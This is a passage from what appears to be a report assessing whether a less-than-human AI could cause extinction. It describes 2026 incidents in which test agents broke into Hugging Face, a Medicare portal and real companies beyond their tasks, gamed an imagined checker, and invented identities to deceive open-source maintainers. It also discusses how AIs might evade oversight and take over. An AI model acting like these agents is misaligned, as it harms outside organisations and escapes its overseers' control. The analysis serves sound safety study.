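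But most people already approve of giving to charity, and it takes only a minute. Someone asked to help with a crime would have to overcome a much stronger reluctance and keep it secret, even from friends who might talk them out of it. AI agents can also be persuaded. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked the agent that ran their office vending machine into giving away its entire stock. An AI that negotiates with criminals could lose its money in the same way.

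Some people might knowingly help the AI for money, out of loyalty to it, or because they share its goal. One helper could solve most of the problems described so far by opening a bank account, signing contracts, passing identity checks and warning the AI when it is about to make an obvious mistake. People already give AIs this kind of help for ordinary purposes. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents access to email, telephone, banking and a browser so that they can run any company. Pion has automated monitoring and a waiting list, but someone with enough skill could build a similar platform without either.

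A helper who only wants money presumably also wants to stay alive. Only the very few people who want everyone dead, including themselves, would knowingly help cause human extinction. The AI would do better to find helpers who misunderstand its aim, but it would then have to keep them from discovering what that aim is.

### Could many weak copies do what one cannot?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs could win by force of numbers. He assumes an AI that can do more or less anything a remote worker can. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more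 hardware and could research how to use it more efficiently, so they might soon number in the billions.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could avoid being switched off by finding human allies to buy property and run servers for them, or by taking over a company's servers while appearing to do useful work there. Once they had a safe base, they could build up factories and weapons. He also argues that competition between AI companies would not protect anyone if the AIs were willing to cooperate against people.

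If the premises hold, the AI's copies would form a hostile population of skilled workers the size of a large country's, with no need for sleep, and would be a danger to everyone else. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that each copy is as able as a person, and a simple AI is by definition less able.

Small differences in ability could decide whether a population of rogue AIs grows rapidly or dies out, because they affect how much each copy earns. Suppose that starting a new copy costs as much as running one for a month. If each copy earns twice its running costs, it can pay for one more copy every month, and one copy becomes about a thousand in ten months. With earnings only 10 per cent above costs, the same growth takes six years. Copies that just break even can't pay for new ones. Luna's revenue roughly equals the cost of its model, before rent and wages. A simple AI is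 much closer to breaking even than the highly paid scientists and traders in Karnofsky's example.

Having many copies is also much more useful when only one has to succeed than when the whole project depends on a single good decision. A hundred thousand copies can write to a hundred thousand people, or look for a weak password on as many computers, and one success is enough. But suppose 101 copies vote on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting makes the result worse when each copy is usually wrong. With copies that are right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

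Copies of one model don't make independent errors, either. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to stop it from giving away money. Seymour approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes this to blind spots the two agents shared because they had the same underlying model. A hundred million copies of an AI may likewise all misjudge their plan in the same way.

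Different models would have different blind spots, but they may not cooperate reliably. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which three models from different companies could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The test rewarded each model only for its own balance, so it made sense to break the agreement. Models with a shared goal might cooperate more reliably. Copies of one model can work together on a large scale, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

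A weaker form of Karnofsky's argument still holds. Many simple AIs could do a great deal of damage through fraud and attacks on computers, because numbers and persistence can make up for poor judgement in those tasks. Even if most of the AIs failed, the rest could keep trying. This doesn't show that they could defeat humanity. To do that, they would have to build things in the physical world and defend them against people who understand that world better than they do.

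### When people supply the missing intelligence

So far, this report has assumed that the AI must act without human help. Wei Dai remarked that a narrow tool becomes dangerous when its user supplies the breadth it lacks, which suggests an easier route. This route would still require planning and an understanding of the world, but people could supply both.

The paperclip story also works if a person supplies the strategy. In this version, the AI is very good at carrying out instructions but can't form a long-term strategy. A person who wants power breaks the strategy into steps for it, makes the decisions that need judgement, hides the operation and pays for more computers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals or understanding of its own. The people behind it spent years planning the attack and gathering intelligence, and the worm carried it out.

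This route requires less of the AI, so it could become possible sooner. But one person can direct only so many agents at a time, which makes having many agents less of an advantage. The person and the AI also have to communicate, and investigators know how to look for communications and payments. The largest difference is that the likely result is disempowerment rather than extinction, because someone who uses AI to seize power wants to be alive to enjoy it and usually wants subjects as well. That disempowerment may still be permanent and terrible. Extinction would require a person who wants it, or one who starts something that neither the person nor the AI can stop.

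This may also no longer count as the simple-AI scenario, because a clever person and a capable tool together have general intelligence. It is better described as a human attempt at mass murder or conquest with an unusually capable tool, and whether it succeeds depends on how much the tool adds to what the person could do without it.

People can also give a mediocre AI the means to do great harm, without meaning to, by trusting it too much. Suppose companies and governments replace most of their experts with cheap AI systems whose work looks good to non-experts. The remaining specialists spend their time patching mistakes. Eventually, after an AI has passed every test and another AI has checked its code, somebody connects it to a nuclear early-warning system. The AI mistakes a group of balloons for missiles, and a war begins.

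In this case people hand the AI control of what they have already built, so it never has to earn money, rent a server or persuade anyone. Even a system with good goals could do the same damage through incompetence. Better AI would not remove the danger if people's trust in it grew faster than its reliability.

But the path to war requires many people to make the same mistake for years, over the protests of the experts they are dismissing and a public already suspicious of AI companies. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep a human decision between a warning and a launch. The AI in this scenario is not resourceful. It stays where people put it and makes one error, as an ordinary faulty program could. Resourcefulness would increase the danger mainly if the AI could get around the people meant to check it.

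## What have AI agents done with internet access so far?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. The companies and some outside investigators have published detailed accounts of what the agents were trying to do, what they used and how much harm they did. Two older cases are useful for comparison: a program that spread widely without any intelligence, and an agent that had the worst possible goal but made no progress towards it.

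### The Morris worm and ChaosGPT

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to use so little of each computer's time that nobody would notice it. It broke into computers by exploiting flaws in common programs and guessing passwords.

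Most of the damage came from Morris's decision to have the worm sometimes copy itself onto machines that already had it. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy, but Morris worried that administrators would block it by making their computers falsely report one, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. A machine that was checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, and each of those went on to check other machines.

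Computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed down or stopped working. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of those then on the internet. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the message got through the clogged network too late. The court put the cost per site at from $200 to more than $53,000.

So a program with no general intelligence can do far more harm than its author intended. But the worm could use only the routes Morris had written into it. Programmers closed those routes over the next few days, and the worm could not search for others.

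In April 2023, an anonymous programmer created ChaosGPT by giving Auto-GPT, the program Bengio uses as his example of a wrapper, a list of goals that began with destroying humanity. The programmer let it run without approving each step. In a video of an early session, ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, read about the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and saved a note about it. It tried to recruit a second agent, which refused to help with anything violent. It also posted threats on Twitter and gained thousands of followers before Twitter suspended its account.

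ChaosGPT had a harmful goal, a browser and a willing operator, but it found facts and never turned them into a workable plan. Reading about a bomb online doesn't bring anyone much closer to having one. Because the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, ChaosGPT's failure is weak evidence about what a current agent would do with the same instructions.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

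Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The attack on it grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to get secret text, called a flag. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened next. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. Many of the agents had an impossible task, since the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken by the intended route.

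OpenAI's agents had begun leaving each other messages two months earlier, during ordinary training. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the store, and OpenAI replaced it with an empty one. But the model that later drove the attack had trained while agents were exchanging these messages.

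On the evening of 8 July, an agent noticed that others were using the new store. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked the other agents for ideas by putting its question in a folder name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents organised themselves quite well. The one that wrote the first message handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but that the others might learn from. When one volunteer fell silent, the others warned each other not to repeat what it had tried.

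The agents did much of this work because of a mistake. They had soon worked out how to calculate their flags without attacking anything. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a program would check the record of their work and fail anyone who hadn't got the flag by the intended method. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received a perfect score.

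Instead, they looked for ways to fool the imaginary checker, and some thought they might find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day the same agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal private files. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join the attack, and about 700 took part overall.

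Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program. That interest was the main motive for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or other agents' work was the main motive for roughly 30 per cent.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, downloaded four private collections of code, and took some other private data, including material from another security test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

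The attack lost most of its force before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model found keys the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store. Activity inside OpenAI's systems that day set off an alert, and the next day the company realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

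### What the agents knew, and what their numbers achieved

Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A search of all the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

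The agents showed some restraint. One refused to join, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, although it kept using stolen credentials. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. One objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the agent didn't send the email.

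These findings about motives are less certain than those about actions. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

The attack is the best evidence so far about what many copies of a model can do together. Having many agents was very useful for searching, because once one agent found the credentials, all the others could use them. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

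Having many agents improved their judgement much less. The whole group kept working around a checker that didn't exist, because the agents had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. On very little evidence, they also claimed to have found patterns in when their computing environments would restart, and their predictions failed. A plan to cause mass deaths would contain many assumptions like these, and most would be harder to test.

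### Attempts to deceive real people

A few weeks later, AISI found that agents it was testing had targeted people as well as computers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve exercises on simulated networks. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

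In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files meant to get people, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code. It did all this to finish the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

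The most serious attempts failed. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

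Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about one in five) included an unauthorised action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Without those, fewer runs might have included an unauthorised action.

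AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their targets were real.

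A second testing organisation announced similar findings on the same day. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), both organisations reported that advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to compromise outside systems in July and had sometimes succeeded.

### Three breaches that began with a false belief

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs for similar cases. It found six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. However, the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,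 the company that provided the test environment.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was given the task of attacking an imaginary company whose name happened to match a real website address. When it had trouble reaching the imaginary company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

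In another run, Mythos 5 came across instructions telling an imaginary company's new programmers to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to create a malicious package with that name and publish it on PyPI, a public registry. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a number, but all of them failed. It finally found a free email provider that would accept it.

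The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. Mythos 5 stole credentials from the company and used them to get further into its systems. Mythos 5 didn't know the company existed when it published the package.

This case shows resourcefulness as well as any of the others, because the agent worked backwards through a chain of obstacles and changed its approach when it got stuck. It also shows uneven ability, since the agent could break into a security company but couldn't get enough money to pay for a phone number.

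Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. When real security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were part of the exercise.

In the third case, an experimental model couldn't reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic notes that only the most recent of its three models stopped for this reason. It says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that three isolated incidents aren't enough to establish that they do.

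The models did this with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and needed no new discoveries. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### The Medicare portal

The agents in all of these tests had been told to attack something, even if they attacked the wrong thing. The agent that broke into an Australian government website in June had the much more ordinary task of finding figures on public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says the task was part of an internal OpenAI test of the model's abilities.

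On 18 June the agent visited a site that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The site blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the restrictions. It read public and non-public files and wrote some files to an internal server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the information consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's visits to three other health and crime statistics sites appeared normal.

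No one intervened at the time. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour and informed the government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The harm was slight, but the case shows that an agent may attack a computer even when its task doesn't involve security. Earlier, on 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to documents it couldn't open. According to OpenAI, it tried to break through the software store to reach them.

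### Large means in the service of small goals

The 2026 agents were trying to get a test score, a secret text or a table of statistics. Seven hundred of them attacked a company to learn how a test was marked. The effort was far out of proportion to the goal, which makes sense for an agent that has only one task and doesn't pay for the computers it uses.

This weakens an argument from the discussion of instrumental goals, that an AI with a limited task has little reason to gather resources because doing so has downsides. The argument holds only if those downsides fall on the AI. OpenAI's agents had budgets that let some of them run for days, and they lost no points for the trouble they caused other people.

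Having a limited goal did restrict some of what the agents did. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent pursuing a score has no use for a company's servers if they are unrelated to that score. This gives some protection against an ordinary goal growing into a campaign against humanity, but it doesn't protect people whose computers are useful to the agent.

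The agents copied data, stole credentials and ran programs. None of the accounts reports physical harm, and no case came close to mass death. The cases therefore provide evidence about the third and fifth steps in the chain, getting means and avoiding being stopped, at least where the means are computers. They don't show a route by which harm could reach everyone.

The most capable agents also weren't simple in the everyday sense. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model did badly on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, so it may well have had less general intelligence than an adult, but it was still a large system with very broad training. In AISI's experiment, the other five models took no unauthorised actions in a combined 44 runs. They may have been less able to act on the internet, or just better behaved.

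A model's size may not be the most important factor. OpenAI had trained its internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. This doesn't prove that the model was more likely to attack, because OpenAI may have started many more copies of it. But developers can train smaller models to be persistent too, and exploiting weak passwords doesn't require much intelligence, since even the Morris worm could guess them in 1988.

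### Warnings or faulty tests?

These incidents may mainly reflect badly designed tests. The developers had turned off the usual filters, some of the tasks were impossible, and in Anthropic's case the model had false information about where it was. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about detecting the Hugging Face attack. If so, the remedy is mostly better testing, and the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in normal use.

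Others see the incidents as warnings of something worse. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. The incidents also aren't isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by the big AI companies defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results.

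The faults in the tests explain why the agents were able to do these things much better than they explain why the agents did them. Anthropic's account fits a model that believes it is attacking a simulation, but not the agents that knew Hugging Face was outside their task, or the runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and kept going. An impossible hacking task doesn't explain the Medicare breach either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

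Tests without filters are meant to bring out a model's most extreme behaviour, so Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is not a good estimate of how often an agent would attack strangers in ordinary use. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, don't provide a good estimate either, because the tasks and opportunities were so different from those in ordinary use.

The fact that the set-ups were faulty is not very comforting for the simple-AI scenario, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home can remove its filters, give it an impossible task and connect it to the internet, on purpose or by accident. That person is also less likely than OpenAI or AISI to have a security team that will eventually notice.

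But agents that knowingly break rules to finish a task may still refuse to kill people for it. The agents attacking Hugging Face wouldn't send one manipulative email, which suggests their rule-breaking had limits. Those limits vary between models. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test sent manipulative messages to strangers without being asked.

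## Could it kill everyone, or only many people?

The AI agents of 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries. A later agent could do far more damage and still leave most people alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies a risk as catastrophic if it could cause, for example, several million deaths. A disaster that killed eight million people would be one of the worst in history, but 99.9 per cent of humanity would survive.

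Chin also complains that people who warn of extinction rarely describe, step by step, how AI could progress from its present abilities to causing it. To help fill the gap, Chin maps routes to six kinds of catastrophe. The route involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ends in mass injury and loss of life, which is far short of extinction.

### Why the last survivors are so hard to reach

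More than eight billion people live in almost every climate, and they change their behaviour when they are in danger. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat or to respond in time.

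Extinction is harder to cause than percentages make it seem. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 survivors.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 80 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,000 |
| 99.99999999 per cent | about 1 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population. If he is right, even the disaster in the third row might not cause extinction.

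Survivors would mostly be in places the disaster missed, along with their neighbours, tools and food. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports to keep out the influenza pandemic and had no deaths from it. Western Samoa, a short voyage away, let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Where the survivors are matters a great deal, because if the 800,000 were instead spread in proportion to today's population, a city of a million would have 100 people left, most villages would have none, and many of the survivors might die alone.

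Suppose a disease reaches 99 per cent of the world's people and kills 99.99 per cent of those it reaches. About 792,000 of the people it reaches survive, along with the 80 million who never catch it. Making the disease deadlier would hardly change the number of survivors. A plan for extinction therefore depends mostly on reaching the people who are hardest to reach, including everyone who has gone into hiding after hearing the news.

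### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could overcome these obstacles. Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

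Vermeer and his colleagues examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change to kill everyone. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, consider whether an AI would want to cause extinction, or estimate its probability. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but he doubts that such figures are much use for policy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also concludes that nobody can accurately guess the odds.

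The team considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in the decision to launch, an AI could deceive the people who make that decision, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. None of these led to extinction in the team's analysis. If an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, billions might die, but some people would probably survive. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

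Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer writes that engineered disease could probably come close to killing everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to infect them or kill them another way. The full report is a little more cautious than his article. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could neither determine whether this route is a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

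Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

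RAND concluded that extinction would be very difficult but perhaps not impossible. This is useful, but a few people's failure to find a route doesn't show that none exists. RAND's hypothesis was also easy to defend because it included the word "conclusively", and hardly any argument about a future technology is conclusive.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that informs the public about such dangers, raised another objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that RAND's staff could think of, and that trying to predict what something much more intelligent will do is not a promising approach. This is a good objection to RAND's study if the AI is superintelligent. It is much weaker for a simple AI, which by assumption can use only what people already know and have, so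 RAND's approach may suit the simple-AI scenario better than the one it was meant for.

### Which of the four abilities could a simple AI have?

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any one of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
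3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The objective is easy to supply, as ChaosGPT's programmer did by typing it in. Keeping it for years is more difficult for current agents, which sometimes lose track of their own plans, as Luna did with its attendance policy. But this is a weak obstacle, because the wrapper can include the goal in the model's input on every pass.

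A simple AI might be able to make some use of physical systems. Agents can already break into weakly defended networks, and an agent with money can order goods from a factory. Running the factory is harder, because someone has to buy raw materials, notice bad batches and fix broken pumps. For the disease route, RAND's team thought an AI would need either human help or robots that can do most kinds of physical work. Those robots don't exist yet, and in the trial that gave novices AI help, very few of them managed the core laboratory tasks.

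RAND's list puts persuasion and concealment together, but they are quite different skills. Language models are already persuasive, and failing to persuade one person often does an AI no harm, but concealment has to work every time. If an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each day without a slip that would expose it (an invented figure), its chance of getting through ten years would be under 3 per cent. The real projects would involve suppliers, inspectors and workers who talk to each other, and the AI would have to remember what it had told each of them. That requires long planning and a good model of what other people know, which a simple AI is likely to lack.

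Operating without people is the hardest of the four. People supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centres need. RAND's team expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI that used disease would therefore lose the infrastructure it runs on before it had found the last survivors. To avoid this, it would need machines that can run power stations, mines and chip factories without people. Managing an entire economy seems to require at least as much general intelligence as people have.

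However, an AI may not have to keep running until the last person dies if the harm continues by itself. Heat-trapping gases, for example, would stay in the air for centuries after every computer had stopped. The AI would still have to release nearly all of the gas before society collapsed, while billions of people were around to notice. Warming could reach everyone, but a simple AI is badly equipped to keep the release secret for the many years it would take. Disease could act quickly, but it would leave survivors, and a simple AI is also badly equipped to find them.

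Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident. Such an AI could hide a huge industrial project for years or run an economy without people, and it is hard to see how it could do that with less general intelligence than an adult.

### Are dumb machines dangerous only to individuals?

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines threaten individual people but not humanity.

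The AI systems he discusses are excellent in one narrow area and useless elsewhere. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces. People who see a machine win at chess or Go tend to assume it is generally clever, so they use it for jobs it can't do. A medical program then recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover, or a self-driving car crashes in a situation its designers did not foresee. These failures harm only the patient or the passenger.

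This was a fair description of the systems Bundy had in mind, but agents can now act directly and are no longer confined to the task somebody has set them. Companies also run the same model in many places, so one fault can appear in many of them on the same day. For example, a thousand hospitals could give the same wrong treatment. Bundy's contrast between individuals and humanity leaves out the cases in between, where a dumb machine could kill thousands or even millions of people. Still, this kind of fault is unlikely to cause extinction, because most people are not in hospital at any one time and doctors would notice that their patients were dying.

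Bundy's one exception is that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction by itself. He thinks the United States came close to this with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 plan for satellites that would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them with lasers. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have checked its decisions. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off earlier warning systems, but people had been there to overrule them.

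The exception is realistic, but according to RAND, even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Together, the two arguments imply that a simple AI could kill a large part of humanity, but they don't include a way for it to kill the rest.

### Does extinction require new technology?

In online discussions of AI risk, some people make the stronger claim that no AI less intelligent than a person could directly wipe out humanity. They point out that they can see no way to do it themselves. They argue that existing weapons would leave survivors, so the AI would have to invent something new, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. But an AI that could invent those could also do AI research, which is easier, and would have used it to make itself too intelligent to count as simple long before it was dangerous.

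The argument is quite persuasive if ability is a single, general thing, but less so if an AI's abilities are uneven, because it could be very good at chemistry and bad at AI research. Improving itself might also require more computing power than the AI could get, or it might soon run out of improvements to make.

A common reply is that the first AI able to kill everyone will probably be only just able to do it. People seem to be about the least intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilisation, since evolution produced them first. AI companies may likewise build an AI just intelligent enough to cause extinction well before they build a superintelligence. This is reasonable if more intelligence always takes more work to build. But it doesn't show how intelligent such an AI would have to be, and the minimum could easily be above human level.

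Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, directly discuss whether superintelligence is required. Their preprint is a conceptual analysis with no new data and no estimate of the probability of extinction. It contains a lot of mathematical notation, but they acknowledge that one of its main quantities, the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, has no agreed unit of measurement. The preprint therefore adds little evidence, but it is useful because it distinguishes claims that people often conflate.

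They argue that a system can have very large effects without outperforming people at everything. It may have one strong skill, a critical job, or so many users that its errors appear everywhere at once. But they add that this doesn't show that moderately capable systems could cause extinction or any other permanent disaster. To show that, someone would have to describe a credible route and explain why safeguards would fail and why the survivors could not recover, which seems a fair standard.

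Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a harmful process from the chance that people survive it. If F is the process and Q is the probability of avoiding extinction once F has happened, the chance that F happens and ends in extinction is

P(F) × (1 − Q).

Suppose two people both think there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster that destroys most governments. One thinks such a disaster would end in extinction one time in 20, which puts the chance of extinction from such a disaster at 0.25 per cent. The other thinks it would do so one time in 10,000, which puts the chance at 5 in a million. Their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 500, even though they agree on how likely the disaster is. Alarming evidence about hacking or fraud would raise both estimates but leave that factor unchanged.

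Dangerous technology already exists, which is the most direct answer to the claim that extinction would require something new. But RAND's three routes support this answer to very different degrees. Nuclear weapons are ready for use, though there are too few to kill everyone. No known disease could kill nearly everyone, so somebody would have to create one. That would take original research of a kind at which even Mythos 5 was weak. Only the heat-trapping gases both exist already and could reach everyone.

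That route requires no new technology, but it does require production on an industrial scale. An AI that spread production of 300 million tonnes over 30 years would have to make 10 million tonnes a year. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of only about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of one banned industrial gas. Existing technology could therefore cause extinction in theory, but a simple AI using this route would have to hide an annual amount more than 700 times as large as the rise those scientists detected.

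### Could collapse finish the job in stages?

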